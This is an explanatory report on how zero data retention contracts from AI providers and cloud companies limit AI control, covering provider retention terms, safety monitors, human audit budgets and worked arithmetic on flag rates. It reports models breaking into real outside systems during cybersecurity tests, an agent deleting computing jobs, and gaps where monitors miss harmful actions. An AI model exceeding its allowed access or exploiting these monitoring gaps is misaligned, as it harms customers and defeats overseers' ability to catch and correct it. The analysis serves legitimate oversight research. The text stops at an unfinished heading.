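# Zero Data Retention Contracts and the Auditing of AI Agents in Enterprise Deployments

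## What are zero data retention and AI control?

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, a company that runs an AI model does not store a business customer's prompts or the model's outputs after answering a request. Businesses seek ZDR to protect the data they send. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), this data includes financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research. AI control is the practice of limiting the harm that an AI model can do even if it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developers or users. ZDR can conflict with AI control because much of AI control depends on someone being able to review a record of what a model did.

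Two large providers took different positions on ZDR in 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). From 9 June Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it has since applied the rule to their successors, up to the 5.2 versions of November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule. On 19 August OpenAI previewed an automated checking system that would let it keep offering ZDR for its strongest models. However, Anthropic is temporarily giving eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models while it introduces an arrangement that keeps monitoring records in the customer's own cloud, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models for particular customers.

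In this report, the provider is the company that runs the model and answers requests, and the customer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or products.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the billing software. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, such as a program that runs commands or edits files. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software normally runs on the programmer's machine, while the model runs on the provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, all prompts and outputs travel between the two in encrypted form.

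The customer's software sends the programmer's instruction, the text of the relevant files and a list of available tools to the provider's servers, which compute an answer. The model cannot run anything itself, so when it needs to act, its answer contains the name of a tool and the arguments for it, such as a command that runs the billing tests. The customer's software runs the command, then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's answer and the tool's result. The loop repeats as long as each new answer requests a tool. Most tool use takes this form, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

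Each new request therefore carries the conversation so far, so one sent late in a session contains most of the transcript (the full record of instructions, outputs, tool calls and their results) unless the software has trimmed older material. But the provider learns what happened on the customer's side only from the text that comes back. If a command deletes a table of policyholders' accounts, the provider receives the command and whatever message it returned, while the insurer holds the table and any log of its deletion.

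Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, namely web search, web page retrieval and code execution. One request can trigger several searches or program runs before the customer's software receives anything.

Records can arise at every one of these points:

| Place | What it may hold | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's machine | Transcript of the session | Customer |
| Customer's databases, servers and code repositories | Effects of the agent's commands, and the systems' own logs | Customer |
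| Provider's monitoring logs | Prompts, outputs and the results of automated safety checks | Provider |
| Provider's storage for particular features | Uploaded files, queued jobs, data from code execution | Provider |
| A cloud platform that resells the model | Retained prompts and outputs | Cloud company, on some platforms |
| Websites and outside tool servers | The requests that reached them | Their operators |

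Claude Code writes its transcripts to the programmer's disk in plain text and keeps them for 30 days by default so that the programmer can resume a session. A ZDR contract restricts only the provider and does not affect these files, so the customer may have the only full transcript.

### Retention, zero retention and training

Under ordinary retention, the time between writing a record and deleting it, called the retention window, is commonly 30 days. OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for all use of its API (the interface through which customers' software reaches the model). It keeps these logs for up to 30 days unless the law or the prevention of harm requires longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days but keeps conversations for up to two years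 if its safety systems flag them as violating its usage policy.

Anthropic's documents differ slightly on whether the company retains conversation content by default. *API and data retention*, written for developers, says it does not, except for Covered Models. A customer who needs certainty has to rely on its own contract.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after it returns the answer. The provider's servers still process the whole text to compute the answer, and the contract governs what remains afterwards. OpenAI's arrangement keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs and overrides any instruction in a request to save the response. Some features, such as batch jobs and uploaded files, need storage to work and are not covered. Anthropic also warns customers that a developer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account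 is not covered by the employer's ZDR. Both providers approve ZDR customer by customer, and both can still retain data in some cases, chiefly to meet legal duties or when certain content is flagged.

A promise not to train on customer data is separate from zero data retention. OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic makes a similar commitment for commercial users of Claude Code. Neither promise requires the supplier to delete the data. A company with only this kind of promise can expect the supplier to store its prompts for some weeks, during which safety systems, and in some circumstances people, can read them.

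### How AI control works

Most work on AI alignment tries to give a model the right aims. AI control starts from the possibility that this has failed. In *AI Control*, by the research organisation Redwood Research, an AI counts as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is "egregiously misaligned". The idea took shape in 2023, when Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood worked on using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger, untrusted ones. According to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on a conference that Redwood held with the research group FAR.AI, the main attraction of control is that testing whether a model can defeat a safeguard is easier than establishing whether it would try to.

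In practice, control starts with a monitor, an automated system (often an AI model) that reads the agent's activity and scores how suspicious it is. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the action, or flags the action or session for human review. A person then reads the flagged activity and decides whether it was harmful, which is called human audit. If the auditor finds real harm, the organisation can undo the damage, take away some of the model's permissions, or retrain the model.

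People can read far less than agents produce. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview described monitors that cover most internal use of its agents. A second automated stage discards 95% of what one of these monitors flags, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. The audit budget is the number of flags that people can review in a given time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a monitor at OpenAI processed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by the company's deliberate tests, and no alerts of the highest severity.

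All these figures come from providers monitoring agents used by their own staff. The provider is also the customer in these cases, so no contract prevents the monitor or the auditor from seeing the transcripts. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies known to have published anything about such monitoring, and finds that they have published too little for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. The Anthropic report contains much less about use by outside customers. It mentions that the company's staff often learn of strange behaviour through users' feedback buttons, emails and social media.

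### Checks during and after a request

Some checks run while the provider is processing a request. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise certain kinds of content, can read the prompt and the answer as it is generated, and stop the exchange. On the customer's side, Claude Code has a mode in which a model approves or blocks each proposed action before the software carries it out. These checks need no stored record, so they are compatible with ZDR. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic, including traffic from customers with ZDR.

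OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its existing ZDR-compatible systems judge each interaction separately and could miss, for example, an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. A check on a single late request might in principle catch that case, because an agent's requests repeat the conversation so far. But it could not connect events in separate sessions or accounts.

Other checks, usually called offline or asynchronous monitoring, run afterwards. They can run slowly, compare many sessions and wait for a person's judgement, but they cannot prevent the action they find. Anthropic defends them by arguing that many harmful actions are reversible and that catching one helps to prevent the next. The company expects a model that attacks at all to attack more than once in most circumstances. Its supporting calculation treats each opportunity as an independent choice. If a model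 had many opportunities and attacked at exactly the rate most likely to produce a single attack, it would still produce exactly one only about 37% of the time. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because no attack at all is equally likely. At that rate, a model that attacked at all would attack more than once in only about 42% of cases. The argument is stronger for a model that is less careful about when it attacks, and it does not apply to a first attack that does irreversible damage.

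Despite these limits, providers are relying more on offline monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported extending it to most remaining internal use of its frontier agents. ZDR obstructs offline monitoring because a monitor that runs a day later needs access to a stored transcript.

### Misuse and misaligned action

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause. The examples in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* are of this kind: state-sponsored espionage, data extortion, and sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one succeeds. A misaligned action is a harmful action that the model takes against the intentions of its user or developer. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests after a configuration error connected them to the internet.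 In one case, according to Anthropic, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that its environment was real. Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned, but narrow in scope because they were trying to solve their assigned exercise throughout.

Contracts and safeguards mostly address misuse. Anthropic's ZDR terms allow storage where the company needs it to comply with law or "combat misuse", and the argument for keeping Covered Model records is based on patterns of misuse. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) noted in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's main safety policy had until then applied primarily to high-stakes misuse by people. OpenAI's August announcement, by contrast, names both dangers.

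The difference between misuse and misalignment affects who can be trusted with the evidence. In a misuse case, the suspect is the customer or somebody using its account, so the provider has good reason to want its own copy. A customer whose agent has gone wrong is more likely to be the victim and has good reason to help. The signs also differ. A misuse classifier looks for dangerous requests, but a misaligned action can be an ordinary administrative command that follows from an innocent prompt. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake inside Anthropic. The monitor flagged both events, but the second stage, which focuses on more serious risks, did not pass them on to a person.

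### What stored records are for

Stored transcripts support AI control in three ways, one of which is human audit. When a monitor's score suggests a problem, an auditor can read the transcript to check whether the monitor was right. For Covered Models, Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open flagged conversations and logs each time they do.

Incident investigators start with a known harm and work backwards to the instructions, commands and reasoning that led to it. They can also experiment on a transcript in ways that a summary of the incident would not allow. After one of the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then reran the model from that point. The model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

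Retrospective detection means finding an attack by searching stored records after it happened, often because a newly discovered case has shown investigators what to look for. Anthropic expects its response to an incident to include a search for similar actions. Such a search may require cross-request detection, which means reading several requests, sessions or accounts together to find a pattern that none of them shows alone. A 30-day retention window limits the search to the past 30 days. Under ZDR, the provider can search only the records that the contract's exceptions allowed it to keep.

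## What can a provider still see under a zero-retention contract?

Under ZDR, a provider still reads each request in full while answering it. Every large provider also makes exceptions that let it keep some data afterwards, for features that need storage, for legal duties and for some kinds of flagged content. These exceptions determine which records a provider's staff could later open to check what an agent did. The terms described here applied in 2026, and providers revise them often.

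### Anthropic

Anthropic now calls its original arrangement Legacy ZDR, to distinguish it from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the newer arrangement that keeps monitoring records in the customer's own storage. Legacy ZDR covers the Messages API, which customers' software uses to send prompts and receive answers, and Claude Code when it runs on a business customer's API key. Claude Code on the Enterprise plan has its own ZDR offering, which Anthropic enables separately. A company with several organisations registered with Anthropic must obtain ZDR for each one.

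Legacy ZDR excludes many other products, including the chat interfaces of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, Claude for Excel, and the Console, a website where developers try out prompts. A company can therefore have ZDR for its programmers' agents and ordinary retention for employees who chat with the same model in a browser. Legacy ZDR also excludes Covered Models unless Anthropic expressly authorises their use.

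Even within the Messages API, some features require Anthropic to store data. It keeps data from batch jobs for 29 days, data from code execution for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Recent versions of its web search and web page retrieval tools use code execution to filter results, so they are ineligible for ZDR unless the developer turns the filtering off. A request that uses an excluded feature usually still succeeds, and Anthropic keeps its data under the feature's ordinary retention policy. A developer could therefore step outside the ZDR arrangement unknowingly by upgrading to a newer version of the search tool, although Anthropic describes using such features as "a choice to step outside" it.

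An agent's eligibility depends largely on where its work happens. Legacy ZDR is compatible with tools that run on the customer's side, such as shell commands, text editing and control of a computer's screen, because Anthropic does not need to store their data. It does not cover Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent and keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. (Customers who host these agents themselves keep the transcripts.) Anthropic may therefore have a complete record of an agent it hosts, but it normally has no record of one that runs on the programmer's machine, as the insurer's does.

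Three kinds of data survive even when a customer uses only eligible features:

- **Classifier results.** Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers in order to enforce its usage policy.
- **Data that the law requires it to keep.** This includes legal holds, which are instructions to preserve possible evidence.
- **Flagged content.** If an automated safety system flags a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years.

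Anthropic's exception for combating misuse also covers "harm", which plausibly includes a destructive act by a misaligned agent. But a misuse classifier may not flag an ordinary database command that deletes the insurer's table of accounts. The exception for flagged content would then not apply, and Anthropic would keep no transcript.

Anthropic also keeps some smaller technical traces. When a customer asks for answers in a fixed format, Anthropic stores the description of that format for up to 24 hours after its last use. The description contains no prompts or outputs, but it can include field names and lists of permitted values, and Anthropic warns health-care customers not to put patient information in it. If a customer enables metrics in Claude Code, Anthropic may also keep usage statistics, which could show an investigator that an agent had been active but not what it had done.

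### OpenAI

OpenAI also offers approved customers a weaker arrangement than ZDR, called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Like ZDR, it keeps their prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring logs, but it leaves every feature available, including those that store data. As with Anthropic, customers under ZDR can still use features it doesn't cover, and OpenAI may then store the data. These features include file uploads, batch jobs, fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's examples) and hosted agents. OpenAI keeps much of this data until the customer deletes it.

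The two companies differ more in how they treat flagged text. OpenAI's automated systems check each request under ZDR, and if they detect a risk, the company receives a signal indicating the type of activity. OpenAI says its staff cannot read customer content under ZDR. In August, it announced Private Safety Processing, a system that checks related requests together, and made the same promise about content that the system flags. OpenAI can decide on enforcement based on the signal, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the underlying text.

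OpenAI uses a classifier to scan submitted images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review even under ZDR, because the law requires the company to report apparent cases.

Under a provision called Safety Retention, OpenAI may also make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. Under another provision, Private Retention, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

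OpenAI must give written notice before either provision takes effect, so the request that first raised suspicion will normally be gone by the time retention begins. The notice also warns a customer who is deliberately misusing the model. If a misaligned agent made the request, evidence of its first harmful action will survive only if the customer kept it. Anthropic, by contrast, can preserve the session that triggered the flag.

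OpenAI's terms are less specific about metadata, meaning data about a request other than its text. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs normally contain customer content and information derived from it, such as classifier outputs. ZDR removes the customer content, so the classifier outputs presumably remain. OpenAI also collects account details, usage statistics and billing information, which it treats as separate from customer content.

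### Models bought through a cloud company

Many businesses buy access to a model from Microsoft, Google or Amazon instead of from its developer. Either the cloud company or the developer may then be the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. For Claude, Amazon is the data processor on Amazon Bedrock, and Google is the data processor on the Google Cloud version that it manages. Anthropic is the data processor on Claude Platform on AWS, on a second Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages, and on Microsoft Foundry.

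#### Microsoft

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure cloud, and OpenAI receives none of the prompts. By default, Microsoft looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a suspicious customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models do most of the reviewing, and authorised employees can read stored text when necessary. Microsoft's equivalent of ZDR, called modified abuse monitoring, ends the storage and the human review, but automated review can still run while the service processes a request. If this finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

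Once Microsoft has turned storage off, customers can check the setting in their Azure account, where an attribute called "ContentLogging" appears with the value "false". This confirms how Microsoft has configured the service but does not independently prove that nothing is stored. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply to have storage turned off, and Microsoft may set stricter criteria for some advanced models.

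Microsoft acknowledges that under the exemption, detection of potential abuse "may be less accurate" without human review. It gives no figure for the loss of accuracy.

Claude works differently on Microsoft's platform because Anthropic operates the model and remains the data processor, although Microsoft also advertises ZDR for sensitive work. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's safety staff, so a customer's text can leave Azure even under the option described as hosted there. The article also quoted a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry. It mentioned the lack of a European processing zone as well, so flagged content may not be the bank's only reason.

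#### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers of its Bedrock service choose a retention mode. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode called "none", in which AWS writes no prompts or outputs to durable storage and shares none with the model's developer. If a customer in this mode calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock blocks the request. Anthropic likewise rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 on its own API if the customer's retention settings do not meet the model's requirement.

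How AWS handles flagged traffic on Bedrock depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis unless the customer obtains full ZDR, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For the Claude Fable models, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, and AWS employees carry it out. AWS may also store and review suspected child abuse images to report them.

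These terms have changed quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026) described a mandatory setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now calls that setting legacy and shares no content with model developers. The change gives customers more privacy, but it also prevents the developer's staff, who know the model best, from reviewing those prompts and outputs.

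#### Google

Whether Google Cloud may log prompts to its own Gemini models depends on the type of contract. Under its standard online terms, Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, keep them for up to 90 days and let authorised employees read them. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

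The exemption alone does not achieve zero retention. Google's models cache data by default, and some keep it in encrypted durable storage for up to 24 hours. A customer who wants nothing stored must turn caching off and avoid several features that Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists, including the Deep Research agent, which keeps session data for seven days. One of Google's interfaces also saves conversations unless the developer tells it not to.

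Google applies the term ZDR more loosely to one of its strongest models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but it stores the logs inside the customer's environment and exempts Master Agreement customers from human review. Google calls these logs "ZDR-aligned". Under that usage, zero retention means that Google's staff cannot read the logs, although its automated systems process them.

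Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* covers other companies' most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable. A customer who accepts it instructs Google to store all prompts and outputs from these models outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, regardless of any earlier choice. The customer also instructs Google to review them with automated tools and, where necessary, people. Some developers grant exemptions. Google's and Anthropic's documentation differ on who receives the data from Claude Fable 5. Google says customers must enable sharing with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic says the retained data is held within the cloud company's environment.

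#### The terms compared

The table sets out what each company keeps when a customer has its zero-retention arrangement and avoids the features that need storage.

| Provider and arrangement | Ordinary content stored | Flagged content stored | Who may read it | Metadata that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | None | Inputs and outputs, for up to two years | Anthropic's safety staff | Classifier results; usage statistics if the customer enables them |
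| OpenAI, ZDR | None | Suspected child abuse images only | OpenAI staff, for those images | Signal giving the type of activity; account, usage and billing data |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring for OpenAI models | None | None | Nobody | Not itemised, but enough to recognise recurring abuse |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models under a Master Agreement | None, if the customer also turns off caching | None by default | Nobody by default | Not itemised |
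| Amazon Bedrock, "none" mode | None | Suspected child abuse images only | AWS staff, for those images | Not itemised |

The companies have similar policies on ordinary content, and "zero" fairly describes how much of it they store. Their policies differ most on flagged content. Anthropic may keep the whole flagged exchange, while OpenAI keeps only a label unless it has first changed the customer's terms. Retention also depends on the sales channel. If a business uses an OpenAI model directly under ZDR, OpenAI keeps no flagged text. If it uses the same model through Bedrock without full ZDR, AWS keeps the flagged text. If it uses GPT Astra through Google Cloud without an exemption, Google keeps everything for up to 30 days.

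### Why customers want these terms

Customers often must keep other people's information secret. A law firm, for example, must protect privileged communications, which are exchanges between lawyer and client that a court normally cannot force them to disclose. Sharing these with an outside company can sometimes put that protection at risk. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described legal research services that send their users' queries through its API and rely on its retention policies when dealing with those users. If the provider changed its retention terms, such a service could end up breaking its own promises.

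Hospitals and banks face similar pressure, though the law does not always require zero retention. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) required customers to use ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring when handling patient data through its API under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It now also permits such use under Safety Retention, which allows its staff to read flagged content. Anthropic offers health-care customers an alternative to ZDR that lets it retain data with encryption, access controls and a log of who has opened it. So a hospital that insists on zero retention may be following its own policy or its promises to patients rather than a rule that forbids storage.

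Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, notes that zero retention may help customers meet this duty. But safety monitoring can itself be a purpose for keeping data, and the customer remains responsible for its own copies.

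A further reason is the risk of theft. Each stored copy of a prompt gives an intruder another chance to steal it, and a coding agent's prompts can include a company's source code. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reported that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of the model's retention requirement. ZDR removes only the provider's copy, not the transcripts on programmers' own disks.

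### The 2025 preservation order

Courts can also order a provider to preserve or disclose stored data. *The New York Times* and other news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging among other things that people used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. The publishers wanted to search OpenAI's records for examples. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, arguing that users who had copied articles might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

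Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang at first refused to order preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the data that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

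OpenAI objected that the publishers had no evidence that deleted conversations were more useful than the tens of billions it already kept, and that compliance would take months of engineering work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete data because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

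The effect on business customers depended on their contracts. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out three outcomes:

- Ordinary API customers lost the usual deletion after 30 days, and OpenAI had to hold their content indefinitely.
- Customers of ChatGPT Enterprise escaped because the court clarified on 27 May that the order did not cover them.
- API customers with ZDR escaped because OpenAI had stored none of their prompts or outputs, so there was nothing to preserve.

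ZDR customers had the most secure position, because it did not depend on a judge's willingness to exempt them. But the order contains no exemption for ZDR, and their position rests on OpenAI's reading that a duty to stop deleting logs does not include a duty to create them. Wang did not rule on whether a court could require a provider to start recording. If a court did, ZDR contracts would not prevent the provider from complying, because they allow retention that the law requires.

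The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October. According to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025), the agreement required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving data from selected accounts.

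Preservation alone gave the publishers no access to data. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reported that Wang ordered OpenAI in a separate ruling to hand over 20 million of the consumer ChatGPT conversations that it kept in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and only the publishers' lawyers could see the logs. OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant to the case.

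The episode gives businesses a practical reason to want ZDR, because a provider cannot surrender a transcript it never stored. But a court could order a provider to preserve or produce a session it kept under an exception to ZDR, such as a flagged session held for two years so that safety staff can examine it.

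## What happens to human audit of flagged actions?

Human auditors need a transcript, and under a ZDR contract the provider usually has none. How much this reduces safety depends on how many flags are false and whether the provider was auditing its customers' agents in the first place.

### From flag to verdict

If a monitor flags a command from the insurer's coding agent to delete a database table, the auditor starts with the task, because a programmer who asked the agent to clear out old test data wanted a deletion, but one who asked it to fix a billing bug probably did not. The earlier steps show what the agent had learned about the table, whether it had worked around a refusal, and whether it had read an outsider's instructions in a file or web page. The flagged command and its result show what the agent tried to delete and whether it succeeded. If the transcript includes the model's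 written reasoning, it may also show whether the agent knew it was overstepping.

The auditor then decides whether the action was harmful and, if so, whether it resulted from misuse, an honest mistake or misalignment. The provider might ban an account for misuse, but a ban would not fix a fault in the model.

Engineers use auditors' verdicts to adjust the monitor. They can filter out a type of flag if most flags of that type turn out to be harmless, or make the monitor more sensitive if auditors find real harm that it scored low. A confirmed flag also prompts a response. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Mythos Preview, the response can include a quick safeguard against a repeat, followed by changes to the model's training.

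The monitor can still flag an action when the text is not retained, because it runs while the provider is processing the request. But the auditor cannot read the text afterwards, and the verdict, the adjustment and most of the response depend on that reading. The provider can still restrict the account or ask the customer what happened, but it cannot check for itself whether the insurer has lost its accounts or some old test data.

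Without human verdicts on flagged actions, the provider also cannot measure how often the monitor is wrong about this customer's agents. It could adjust the monitor using sessions from its own staff or from customers who allow retention, but an insurer's agents may do things that appear in neither. OpenAI lets a customer share the underlying text when appealing a penalty, which partly fills this gap. But customers mostly appeal when they think the provider is wrong, so OpenAI would learn about false alarms this way and little about real harm.

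Auditors make mistakes too, and stored text lets others correct them. In August Anthropic reported that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' flags as false positives. These flags concerned training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, and the mistakes left flawed environments in use too long. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A reviewer can re-examine a training environment that still exists, but not a session the provider has deleted.

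### An illustrative day of flags

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agents of a provider's ZDR customers take 2,000,000 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. A monitor flags 0.1% of all actions, including 80% of the harmful ones.

- Flags per day: 2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000
- True flags per day, on average: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- Share of flags that are true: 1.6 ÷ 2,000 = 0.08%, or one in 1,250

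This monitor is useful, since a flagged action is 800 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. Almost all of its flags are still false, because harmful actions are so rare.

The assumed flag rate is lower than the published ones. In April, Anthropic's internal monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of the traffic they processed, and a rate of 1% would produce 20,000 flags a day in the example. The assumed catch rate is within the range of Anthropic's tests, in which one monitor caught 72% of the synthetic misaligned reasoning in one set and 96% of the conversations in another set, selected for stealthiness. Nobody knows the true rate of harmful actions in customers' deployments.

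#### Sorting by category and severity

A provider without the text might still receive a category and severity for each flag, such as "destructive command, high severity". These labels describe the action, but whether it was harmful depends largely on what the user had asked for and what the agent already knew. A command that deletes a database table would get the same labels whether or not the programmer wanted the table deleted.

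Labels can narrow the search if harmful actions cluster in certain categories. In the best case, every true flag in the example might fall into one category that holds a tenth of all flags. The provider would then know to focus on those 200 flags, of which 1.6 were true, but it could not open any of them to find out which were true.

An automated second check can do more, and ZDR need not prevent it. A provider could run a slower, more thorough monitor on each flagged request before discarding the text. Anthropic tested the second stage of its system, which discards 95% of the first stage's flags, by mixing five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's traffic. The second stage kept four of them. If the same rates held in the example, 100 flags would remain each day, of which an average of 1.28 would be true.

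Five transcripts are too few to establish a rate, and later results were less encouraging. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases lost most of the true alarms. Even on the better figures, about 99 of the 100 remaining flags would be false, so a person would still have to read them.

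#### A budget of 200 audits

Now suppose the provider does have the text and can pay for 200 audits a day. At 15 minutes each, these would occupy about six people full time. The table shows what the audits would achieve, assuming auditors recognise harm whenever they read it.

| What the provider has | Flags that people read each day | Harmful actions found each day |
|---|---|---|
| Category and severity only | None | None |
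| Text, with flags chosen at random | 200 of 2,000 | 0.16 |
| Text, after a second automated stage | All 100 that remain | 1.28 |
| Text, with every true flag in one known category | All 200 in that category | 1.6 |

If auditors choose flagged actions at random, they find a harmful one about once every six days, and each harmful action has only an 8% chance of being both flagged and audited. This may be enough to catch a recurring fault. If the model keeps taking two harmful actions a day, auditors have a 69% chance of finding at least one within a week and more than a 99% chance within a month. They would then know what to search for. But random audits offer little protection against a single irreversible action.

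In practice, humans closely audit only a small share of flagged actions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, described a monitor that raised about 10,000 flags a week on the company's own use of Claude Code. After automated filtering, a researcher read summaries of the remaining flags and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags raised. Anthropic could look closely at only a tiny part of the text even though it had access to all of it.

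#### Blocking every flag

A provider that cannot audit its flags could instead block every flagged action. In the example, this would stop 1.6 harmful actions a day along with 1,998 harmless ones. The 0.4 harmful actions a day that the monitor missed would still go ahead.

Wrongly blocking one action in 1,000 can interrupt a large share of long tasks, because an agent takes many actions in each one. If false alarms occurred at random, a task of 200 actions would have an 18% chance of being blocked at least once, and a task of 1,000 actions would have a 63% chance. If each block took a programmer ten minutes to resolve, customers would lose about 333 hours a day, the working time of about 42 people.

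The provider could let the user approve a blocked action, which would make the programmer the auditor. At Anthropic, Claude Code usually asked employees to approve any command outside their list of permitted types, but their review appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic attributed this to users growing less careful because nearly every command was harmless. Most users had also set the software to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

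Blocking works better where false alarms do little harm. After the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm there wastes a test run, while one that ended the insurer's billing run could delay payments to its customers.

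### Were providers auditing outside deployments at all?

ZDR can only prevent audits that a provider would otherwise carry out. Anthropic's risk reports suggest that the contracts prevented few audits in early 2026, because the company had no system for finding sabotage in customers' sessions under any contract.

The February report assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic's automatic monitors did not cover outside deployments, and it had no monitoring for such sabotage there beyond the ordinary channels for voluntary reports from users and researchers. A customer with ordinary 30-day retention therefore got no more sabotage auditing than a customer with ZDR, although Anthropic might still have the 30-day customer's text if somebody reported a problem in time.

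Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, two of which involved other organisations. It rated monitoring a moderate safeguard against sabotage of research at other AI developers and a weak one against distorted decisions in major governments. It gave almost the same reasoning for both. Anthropic could see far less at third parties than in its own offices, but it thought their operators would have "a fairly good chance" of noticing steps towards catastrophe, either in the model's visible reasoning or through clumsy and inexplicable behaviour. It did not explain why the ratings differed, but perhaps slanted advice is harder to recognise than a spoiled experiment.

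This argument holds up fairly well under ZDR, since a customer can see its own sessions regardless of what the provider stores. But it depends on somebody watching those sessions. Anthropic observed that its own employees approved commands carelessly, which weakens the argument, and an agent that works overnight may have no operator watching.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It based this less on monitoring than on evidence that Opus 4.6 had no consistent harmful goals and had limited ability to carry out complex plans unnoticed. It also expected a substantial share of the risk to arise inside Anthropic, where its models get powerful access earliest. This is a reasonable ground for monitoring its own agents first, but it gives customers no protection if the evidence about the model's goals is wrong.

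#### METR's review

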